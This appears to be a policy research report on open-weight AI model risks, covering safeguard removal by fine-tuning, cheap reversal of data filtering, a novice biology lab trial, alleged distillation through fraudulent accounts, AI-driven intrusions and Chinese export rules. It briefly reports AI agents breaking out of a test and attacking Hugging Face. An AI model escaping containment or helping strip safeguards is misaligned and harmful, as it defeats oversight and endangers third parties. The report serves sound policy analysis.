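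The baseline has since risen a long way in cybersecurity. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. A year later Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one run out of ten, and GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. These results come from different tests, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from them, but the change is too large to dismiss. A developer could now publish a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss and truthfully say that it added little to what people could already download.

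The change in the baseline is less clear for biology, because CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers were accurate. Malicious fine-tuning might raise the later models' hacking scores above the published ones. The gpt-oss study gives some reason to expect a small gain, since OpenAI's own training methods barely improved a model that already had extensive general training. But the study's hacking data came from puzzles and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and a better-equipped attacker might achieve a larger gain.

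### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Researchers have therefore looked for tamper-resistant training, which is meant to stop later fine-tuning from restoring a dangerous ability. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that when other teams test them, the best withstand only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues also found no technical report that mentioned this kind of training among ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025.

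Another approach is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter, which used only keywords, removed 8 to 10% of documents. A more selective version added a trained classifier to avoid discarding harmless biology, and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

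The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects, and scored no better than chance on a version of the test without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Unrelated fine-tuning, which can accidentally weaken other safeguards, had no effect on the filtered models.

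These models were small by current standards, and the test measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers also chose the attacks themselves, so someone else might find a better one. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The public dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and hazardous material would require rarer expertise.

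Filtering also did little when the user supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models biology questions and a passage containing the answers, and the filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the user both trained the model further and supplied documents. This weakness may not matter much for material that is easy to find, because the user could read it without a model. It matters more if the model can combine many papers or explain them to someone who would not otherwise understand them. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model ignorant of biology might also be a poor research assistant in biology. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

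The gpt-oss study describes a less successful attempt at filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Perhaps the remaining half was enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues take this to suggest that the results of filtering depend heavily on how a developer does it, and complain that developers seldom publish enough detail for others to compare.

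### Whether filtering works better on larger models

In the experiments so far, filtering has had a greater effect as models grew, although larger models may learn more from whatever a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing individual medical words and phrases left the model no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.

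The 7,000-fold figure applies to a model that never sees the missing data, so an attacker who has that data doesn't have to spend that much more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker's costs can differ with and without the data. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Again, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Between the smallest model and the largest, predictions of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much as they did without filtering, while predictions for other proteins improved 99% as much.

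Further training on the relevant data restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, with the 3-billion-parameter model, cost between $47 and $79. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset already exists. The cost of recovery rises with model size, but it starts very low. The data may also be easier to find for proteins, since biologists share large databases of sequences for ordinary research. Such easy recovery is a serious weakness because developers of biological models rely on filtering and usually publish the weights.

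### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. Knowledge of a particular pathogen is precise and comes from a small fraction of the training text, so a filter can remove most of it without affecting much else. A tendency, such as a willingness to write abuse, doesn't depend on particular facts, and models trained without abusive text can still be led to produce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

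Hacking fits neither description well. It involves some specialised knowledge, but most of it is programming, reading other people's code and persisting with a long task. To limit this ability, a filter would have to remove much of the training material that makes a model useful to programmers, including material on finding and repairing flaws. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attack and defence in cybersecurity. The gpt-oss results suggest that it would be difficult, because the model failed mostly through general weaknesses, and fixing those would make it better at hacking whether or not it had read about hacking.

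A developer can therefore publish a capable model that knows little about dangerous viruses, at least until somebody restores the knowledge. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at attacking software may not be possible. Release rules could require developers to filter out dangerous biology, but to limit hacking they would have to require developers to delay or withhold the weights.

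### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Someone with accurate answers about biology still has to do the laboratory work, such as growing cells or making a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help with that work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the ordinary internet, and the 77 in the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

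The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using chatbots. Their tasks together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

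Four people in the chatbot group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That is too few successes for the difference to be meaningful. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this could also be chance. People in the chatbot group also tended to get further through the steps of each task before stopping. Chatbots were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

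Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks combined, the estimate is 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 9%, with an interval from about 5% to 16%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so these estimates are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

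The trial tested only closed chatbots, but its results are relevant to open-weight models. One of the chatbots was o3, which OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss roughly matched in biology. Because the classifiers were also off, the trial is a reasonable guide to what a novice could have done in a laboratory with the best open-weight models of August 2025. It is evidence against the claim that those models turned beginners into competent virologists.

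The trial neither confirms nor refutes the third premise for current models. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so even the mid-2025 models might have helped more than the main result suggests. Models have also improved. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 on general tests, and GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in the trial. If newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, they remove one of the obstacles that stopped participants in 2025. But if the main obstacle is handling cells and judging by eye whether they are healthy, better written advice may not help much. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and that later models and tools could have different effects.

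The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual. Downloading a model doesn't provide any of the equipment, and screening DNA orders works regardless of which model the attacker has.

### What comes with the weights, and what the rest costs

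Hacking is the best evidence for the third premise. It happens entirely on computers, and the training that makes a model good at programming already supplies much of the skill. A user still needs hardware, a target and enough judgement to direct the work, but probably no further training. Written knowledge of biology also comes with the weights unless the developer has filtered it out thoroughly. If it has been filtered out, an attacker needs data and some machine learning skill to put it back. Practical laboratory ability does not come with the weights, though a model may help someone acquire it.

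When an attacker does need to train a model further, the computation required is tiny compared with the thresholds that states might verify. The six-operations rule gives about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the 305 million tokens used against the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. The table compares this and other cases with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The last row is an upper bound that assumes OpenAI's hypothetical attacker gets as much computation per dollar as DeepSeek did when training V3.

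| Added training | FLOP | Share of a 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Longest attack on the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^19 | About 1/800,000 |
| Restoring the 3-billion-parameter protein model of Maiwald and colleagues | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 | 1/700,000 to 1/400,000 |
| Teaching R1's reasoning to a 32-billion-parameter model | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 | 1/6,000 to 1/4,000 |
| A budget of $1 million to $10 million, as in Wallace and colleagues | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 | 6% to 60% |

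Larger models need more computation, but not enough to change the conclusion. If Kimi K3 used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters for every token, which would be unusual for a model of that size, training it on 305 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/2,000 of the threshold. Training it on ten times as many tokens would take 1/200 of the threshold. Lowering the threshold a thousandfold, to 10^22 FLOP, would subject only the last row of the table to inspection. The attack on the filtered models took roughly ten hours on a single data-centre chip, far too little for inspectors to find by counting chips.

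An attacker with $1 million to spend is easier to detect. Spending that much in a month at $2 per chip-hour means running about 700 chips, and inspectors who tracked computing clusters of that size might notice them. The training would still be legal under a 10^25 threshold, and would look much like an ordinary company adapting a model for its own business. In OpenAI's study, even a programme designed with such a budget in mind added almost nothing to the model's hacking ability.

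Once one capable attacker has defeated a model's safeguards and published the result, other users need only download it and have the hardware to run it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist with their safeguards deliberately disabled, so a user who wants one doesn't need to know how to make it. Somebody who restored filtered knowledge could publish the resulting model in the same way.

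The added training is too small for inspectors to find, as the third premise holds. But in these experiments it mostly removed refusals or restored what a filter had taken out, and did much less to create new abilities. A released model's abilities depend mainly on the original training run, which is large enough to inspect when the model is near the frontier. To learn how dangerous a release would be, inspectors would have to test a version modified as an attacker would modify it, before the weights became public.

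## Records of copying and misuse

In 2026, American developers and officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a far larger scale than researchers had tried in experiments. Security companies began to find attackers using open-weight models in real intrusions. Most of the evidence comes from companies and governments with a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can check little of it.

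### The campaigns Anthropic alleges

In the post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so buyers there go through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

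Anthropic later made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. It wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The table compares each company's alleged total with the 804,745 examples that DeepSeek used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models.

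| Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Multiple of DeepSeek's R1 examples | Abilities the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.2 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 4 | Long tasks with tools, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16 | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 36 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

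One long task can take many exchanges, so a campaign can yield fewer training examples than exchanges. But the larger campaigns, if they happened as described, could still have supplied far more material than DeepSeek's student models needed.

The Alibaba traffic averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might produce, so a provider that examined accounts one at a time would see little wrong. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts.

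DeepSeek's alleged campaign was the smallest but combined several methods. DeepSeek allegedly used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others to have Claude grade answers so that the grades could be used for reinforcement learning. Most copying experiments did not combine methods this way. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

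Anthropic claims "high confidence" in naming the companies. It cites internet addresses and request metadata, which it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Its post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it. The totals may also include traffic unrelated to distillation. Lawfare reports that professors, students, programmers and hobbyists use the same resale market, and Anthropic says that one network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An AI company's engineers might also use Claude just to write code.

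OpenAI also complained to a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory against six companies (the four in the table, StepFun and Z.ai). MeriTalk reports that the agencies describe billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory may not be independent confirmation of Anthropic's accusations, because Anthropic had been sharing its technical indicators with the authorities.

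Chinese officials reject these accusations. When the White House made a similar charge in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Alibaba had not replied to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation was a common industry technique and that Anthropic wanted to kick away the ladder. Distillation is a common technique, and Anthropic agrees that it is often legitimate, but that doesn't rebut the claim about fraudulent accounts.

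### The claim about Kimi K3 and Fable

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls, and had used them in Thailand. The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded" and Moonshot did not immediately reply, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The researchers interviewed in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, noted the lack of evidence, and some stressed K3's technical innovations.

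The dates make the claim less plausible but do not rule it out. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who says Moonshot was already evaluating K3 in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to distil. The US government also had Fable withdrawn about a month before K3's launch. But copying can be quick. At the rate alleged against Alibaba, a week would yield about 4.5 million exchanges. Even if K3 used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, one training pass over a data set as large as DeepSeek's would take about 61,000 chip-hours at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, or about 30 hours on 2,000 chips. Moonshot could therefore have trained a nearly finished model on Fable's answers.

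The model's own answers are better evidence. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3's training data therefore seems very likely to have contained a good deal of Claude's text. However, K3 could have absorbed that text from the web, as DeepSeek's base model did with OpenAI's answers. The name "Claude" also does not show whether the text came from Fable or from the older models that Moonshot allegedly queried before February.

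In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. The case fits Kratsios's claim, but its summary doesn't name the company responsible.

### How much the copying contributed

Anthropic writes that the rapid advances of the companies it accuses depend "in significant part" on American models. The three agencies go further, calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The State Department was more restrained in an April cable seen by Reuters, arguing that the copies match American models on selected benchmarks but not in full performance. Just Security cites a Brookings view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories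 come close to the frontier with far less computation. None of them estimates how much distillation contributes.

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion copied tokens would be a few hundredths of one percent of a base model's training data. But the examples used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models totaled only 4.3 billion tokens. This rough comparison suggests that copying on the alleged scale could have shaped the last stages of training without replacing pre-training, so the accusers and the researchers who admire K3's engineering could both be right.

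Kratsios's accusation about chips also suggests that copying alone is not enough to get a frontier model, since a company that could get one that way would have little use for restricted servers in Thailand. If the accusation is true, it shows a weakness in counting chips country by country. The inspectors' total C has to include chips that a company uses abroad, or C − A will be too low.

Anthropic says that distillation undermines export controls but also strengthens the case for them, since copying at scale needs advanced chips. The first claim is plausible, but the second is weaker because fine-tuning on copied answers takes few chips. Chip limits would do more to slow the training of the base model and any reinforcement learning that follows.

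### Why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking

Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading US models at building exploits, although its general scores were strong. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests and answers, could explain the gap. The classifiers block advanced hacking, so data collected from Claude would contain a lot of programming and very little exploitation. The British and American institutes switched off such safeguards when they tested the US models, so they measured abilities that a copier could not easily have reached through a public service.

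If this is right, a closed developer can stop some of its most dangerous abilities from spreading through distillation. But K3's ordinary lag behind closed models explains the result about as well. If K3 was six months behind, as Zvi guessed, it matched the closed models of January 2026, which according to Anthropic could not yet build complete exploits without human help. K3 would then have failed to build them in July even if Moonshot had never queried Claude.

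How much filtered outputs explain K3's weakness at hacking depends on how good K3 is in general. The Insider reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that made large jumps in hacking in April, so a model equal to it should have hacked better than K3 did. However, open-weight models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private tests, which makes the estimate of a six-month lag more believable. If K3 is that far behind, filtered outputs may explain little or none of its weakness.

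Moonshot may also have chosen not to train K3 much on hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Business Standard* that the company scaled down the offensive abilities of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that several Chinese developers did the same after Beijing proposed an export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. K3 came out months before that proposal and did not refuse to help the institutes' testers, so it seems less likely that Moonshot deliberately limited its hacking abilities.

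GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on filters. It could build complete exploits when it appeared, only a month after K3. Its developer, Z.ai, is one of the six companies in the agencies' advisory. Z.ai may have got hacking material past the filters, since chemistry experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that safeguards stop only part of a skill from being copied. Perhaps more likely, Z.ai developed the ability through its own training on code, which filters on a closed model do not prevent.

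### Attackers who use DeepSeek

The largest documented case of misuse involving an open-weight developer's model appears in a report of 29 October 2026 by CrowdStrike, an American security company. CrowdStrike reports that a hacking group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power. CrowdStrike believes that the group broke into about 140 of the organisations, though in some cases with only moderate confidence. It confirmed further activity inside nine, where the attackers installed a backdoor and began exploring the network.

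The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of what it has found and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the group mainly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person stayed in charge and typed instructions in Chinese. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers typing by hand issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

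The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. At the prices in AISI's tests, that would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus. The real mix of tokens was surely different, but for an operation against 200 targets, the difference in cost could easily determine the choice of model.

Neither outlet reports whether the attackers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines or bought access from a service. The difference matters for the argument about open release, because only a service could have kept records or closed the attackers' account. ARTEX can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the case doesn't prove that the attack needed open weights. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of its misuse, but copies still circulate, which makes it as hard to recall as a released model.

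The evidence on why attackers like DeepSeek is better. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. TeamT5's chief analyst says in The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* that the model is relatively powerful and has very few safeguards against hacking. One group used it to write exploits, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI, though other things may have changed over the same period.

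TeamT5's researchers had found no incident involving Kimi K3, which they think costs hackers too much to run. A state could afford to rent a server for it but might not think this worthwhile. Experienced hackers seem to get enough out of a cheaper, weaker model. Estimates of the lag indicate when the best abilities become public, but these groups were already using weaker models. Those models, like DeepSeek-V3.2, may also have been trained with too little computation to reach a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

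### Misuse of closed models, and a defence with open ones

Attackers have also misused closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that had used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. In September 2026, the company reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

In one operation described in that report, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They set up AI agents to test their malware against security products and keep rebuilding it until it went undetected. In another, criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Members of the group also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it against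 other targets for about three weeks. Such traffic would at first seem to the provider to come from a legitimate customer.

Anthropic found all these operations in its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which had working safeguards. It reports no malicious hacking with the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Attackers also combine closed and open models. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to execute commands.

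Defenders have used open weights too. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, The Decoder reported. The attackers were closed models. Defenders with a model of their own can examine an intrusion without sending confidential records to another company. A closed model's filters may also refuse to analyse malicious code, because an attacker could ask the same questions. Rules that delayed the release of a strong hacking model would take this option away from defenders who lack privileged access to a closed one.

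### What providers and investigators can see

These cases can't show whether attackers misuse open or closed models more often. If attackers misuse a kind of model N times and outsiders learn of a fraction d of the cases, the number of reports is R = N × d. The true ratio of open to closed misuse is then

N_open / N_closed = (R_open / R_closed) × (d_closed / d_open)

Suppose there are ten reported cases involving closed models and ten involving open-weight models. If outsiders learn of half the closed-model cases and a twentieth of the open-weight ones, the true numbers are 20 and 200. Nobody knows either fraction, but there is good reason to think that the fraction for open-weight models is much smaller.

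Anthropic can read the exchanges on its own service, so it may notice an attack that fails or that the victim never discovers. When attackers run a private copy of a model, someone must first find the intrusion and then work out which model they used. That usually takes a mistake by the attackers. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions, and investigators caught a Chinese hacking-software company using ChatGPT after finding its screenshots on a public shared drive. TeamT5 says it cannot always identify the model.

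Trends are just as hard to establish. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October. Attackers may have become nearly three times as active, or CrowdStrike may have learned to recognize the traces ARTEX leaves. Anthropic warns that its published cases aren't typical of misuse, because it chose the most notable ones.

The commercial interests behind the claims also differ. Anthropic sells closed models, and in its letter about Alibaba it asked Congress to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to chips and to penalise those it accuses of distillation. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. Anthropic has less to gain from admitting that spies and criminals used Claude, although such a report also advertises its ability to catch them. National Law Review's *VAPOR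 PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda attacks included installing protective software such as its own. Kratsios spoke for an administration that was considering sanctions against Moonshot. DeepSeek and Moonshot could settle part of the dispute by letting an outside body examine their training data, which a verification agreement might also require.

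## What governments and developers have done about release

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones partly because developers need time to build a model as good, which depends on chips, algorithms and distillation, and partly because they may then choose to withhold the weights for a while. Until the autumn of 2026, withholding added very little to a total lag of four to seven months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after offering it as a service on 16 July, and Z.ai withheld those of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. With the same technology, the lag would have been far longer if these companies had sold access and never published the weights.

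Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so one government could change whether most of them release their weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or other means. He infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but he thinks they had not settled their policy when he wrote in August. In a speech a month earlier, Xi Jinping had called for openness and open source, but also for AI to stay secure and controllable.

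Webster points out that openness put Chinese models into products around the world, drew investors and staff to start-ups, and challenged the high prices of American companies. It also suits developers who are short of chips and struggle to serve customers while training the next model, since people who download a model supply their own hardware. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change Beijing's mind about openness, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches domestic networks closely.

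### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies. The ministries would ban the export of six of these and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a briefing by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

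The most important entry for open release covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and training methods. A company would need a licence to export this technology if the model met any of three conditions. The table is based on an account in the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), which relies on Epoch AI's estimates of model size and computation.

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Main weakness |
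|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 | Misses capable models trained cheaply |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Developers can choose a slightly smaller size |
| In the global top ten at the time of export | Unclear | The draft names no ranking |

The computation trigger is 10^26 FLOP, the same figure that the Biden administration used in 2023 and that California uses now. If the largest Chinese runs grow 4.5 times a year, the rate Kumar and Manning's figures suggest for the frontier, they will reach it in about 13 months. Until then, the parameter trigger will cover more Chinese models. ChinaTalk considers it a better measure of the Chinese frontier, because developers short of chips often build mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters but need relatively little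 computation to train.

Neither number measures danger. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that can build complete exploits, falls below both, since no Z.ai model has two trillion parameters. It could still meet the top-ten condition, which is very broad. A model might qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, its safety, its training efficiency or how often people use it worldwide. Rankings also differ, so a developer may not know in advance whether it needs a licence.

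The top-ten condition is a relative threshold. The Ministry of Commerce also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to its answers to reporters reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). That makes sense if the aim is to protect a technological lead, but not if it is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk likewise reads the large-model entry as mainly protecting intellectual property.

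The cyber entries look more like an attempt to prevent misuse. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if it passes certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if the AI exceeds a specified level. The Ministry of Commerce justifies the ban by citing the harm that "non-state actors" could do with such tools, a concern close to that of Western opponents of open release.

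### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

Anybody can copy published weights, whereas exported machinery goes to a particular buyer. The ministry would exempt AI technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release. For other AI technology, it lists open-sourcing among the kinds of export that would receive automatic licences, so companies could proceed almost as soon as they filed.

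Publishing a large model that meets one of the three conditions would therefore be an export, though one that officials expect to approve. Once the weights were public, the controls would no longer apply to them. In this form, the rule would give the government notice of a release and perhaps a last chance to object, depending on whether officials can refuse an automatic licence and what they ask for in the filing. The ministry has not published all the details, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

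Akin also says the rules would treat the two kinds of entry differently. The exemption for public technology covers every AI entry, including the banned ones, but automatic licences are available only for technology that needs a licence. A developer therefore could not lawfully open-source a banned hacking tool after the rules took effect, although a tool that was already public would be exempt. According to ChinaTalk, the draft gives companies an incentive to release large models before the catalogue becomes final, so it could shorten the lag at first and lengthen it later.

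A temporary registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement and applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign company take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. The rule does not mention open-sourcing by name, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of authorising use abroad, and an open-source licence authorises foreigners to use the weights. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open release.

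At least two developers decided that they should register. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). MiniMax itself said that it had registered the open release of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. These registrations suggest that officials treat publication as an export in practice, but two cases are weak evidence of what the final law will require.

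In the ministry's view, a Chinese company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through a website or programming interface isn't exporting anything. Installing the same model on a foreign customer's machines would need a licence. This gives companies a reason to sell access instead of handing over weights, and selling access lets the developer watch for misuse. But a competitor could still distil the model and publish the copy.

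### After the consultation

Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. On 17 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, defended the measures and still described them as proposals. Two law firms' notes dated 1 and 3 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), also described them as proposals, though the lawyers may have written both before comments closed.

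For now, companies must register but cannot rely on the promised automatic licences. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn their clients not to treat the draft's concessions as exemptions already in force. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke judges that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now.

### Whether the draft changed what developers released

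Some developers became more cautious that autumn. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it earlier that month, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models were still better than their predecessors at defensive cybersecurity work.

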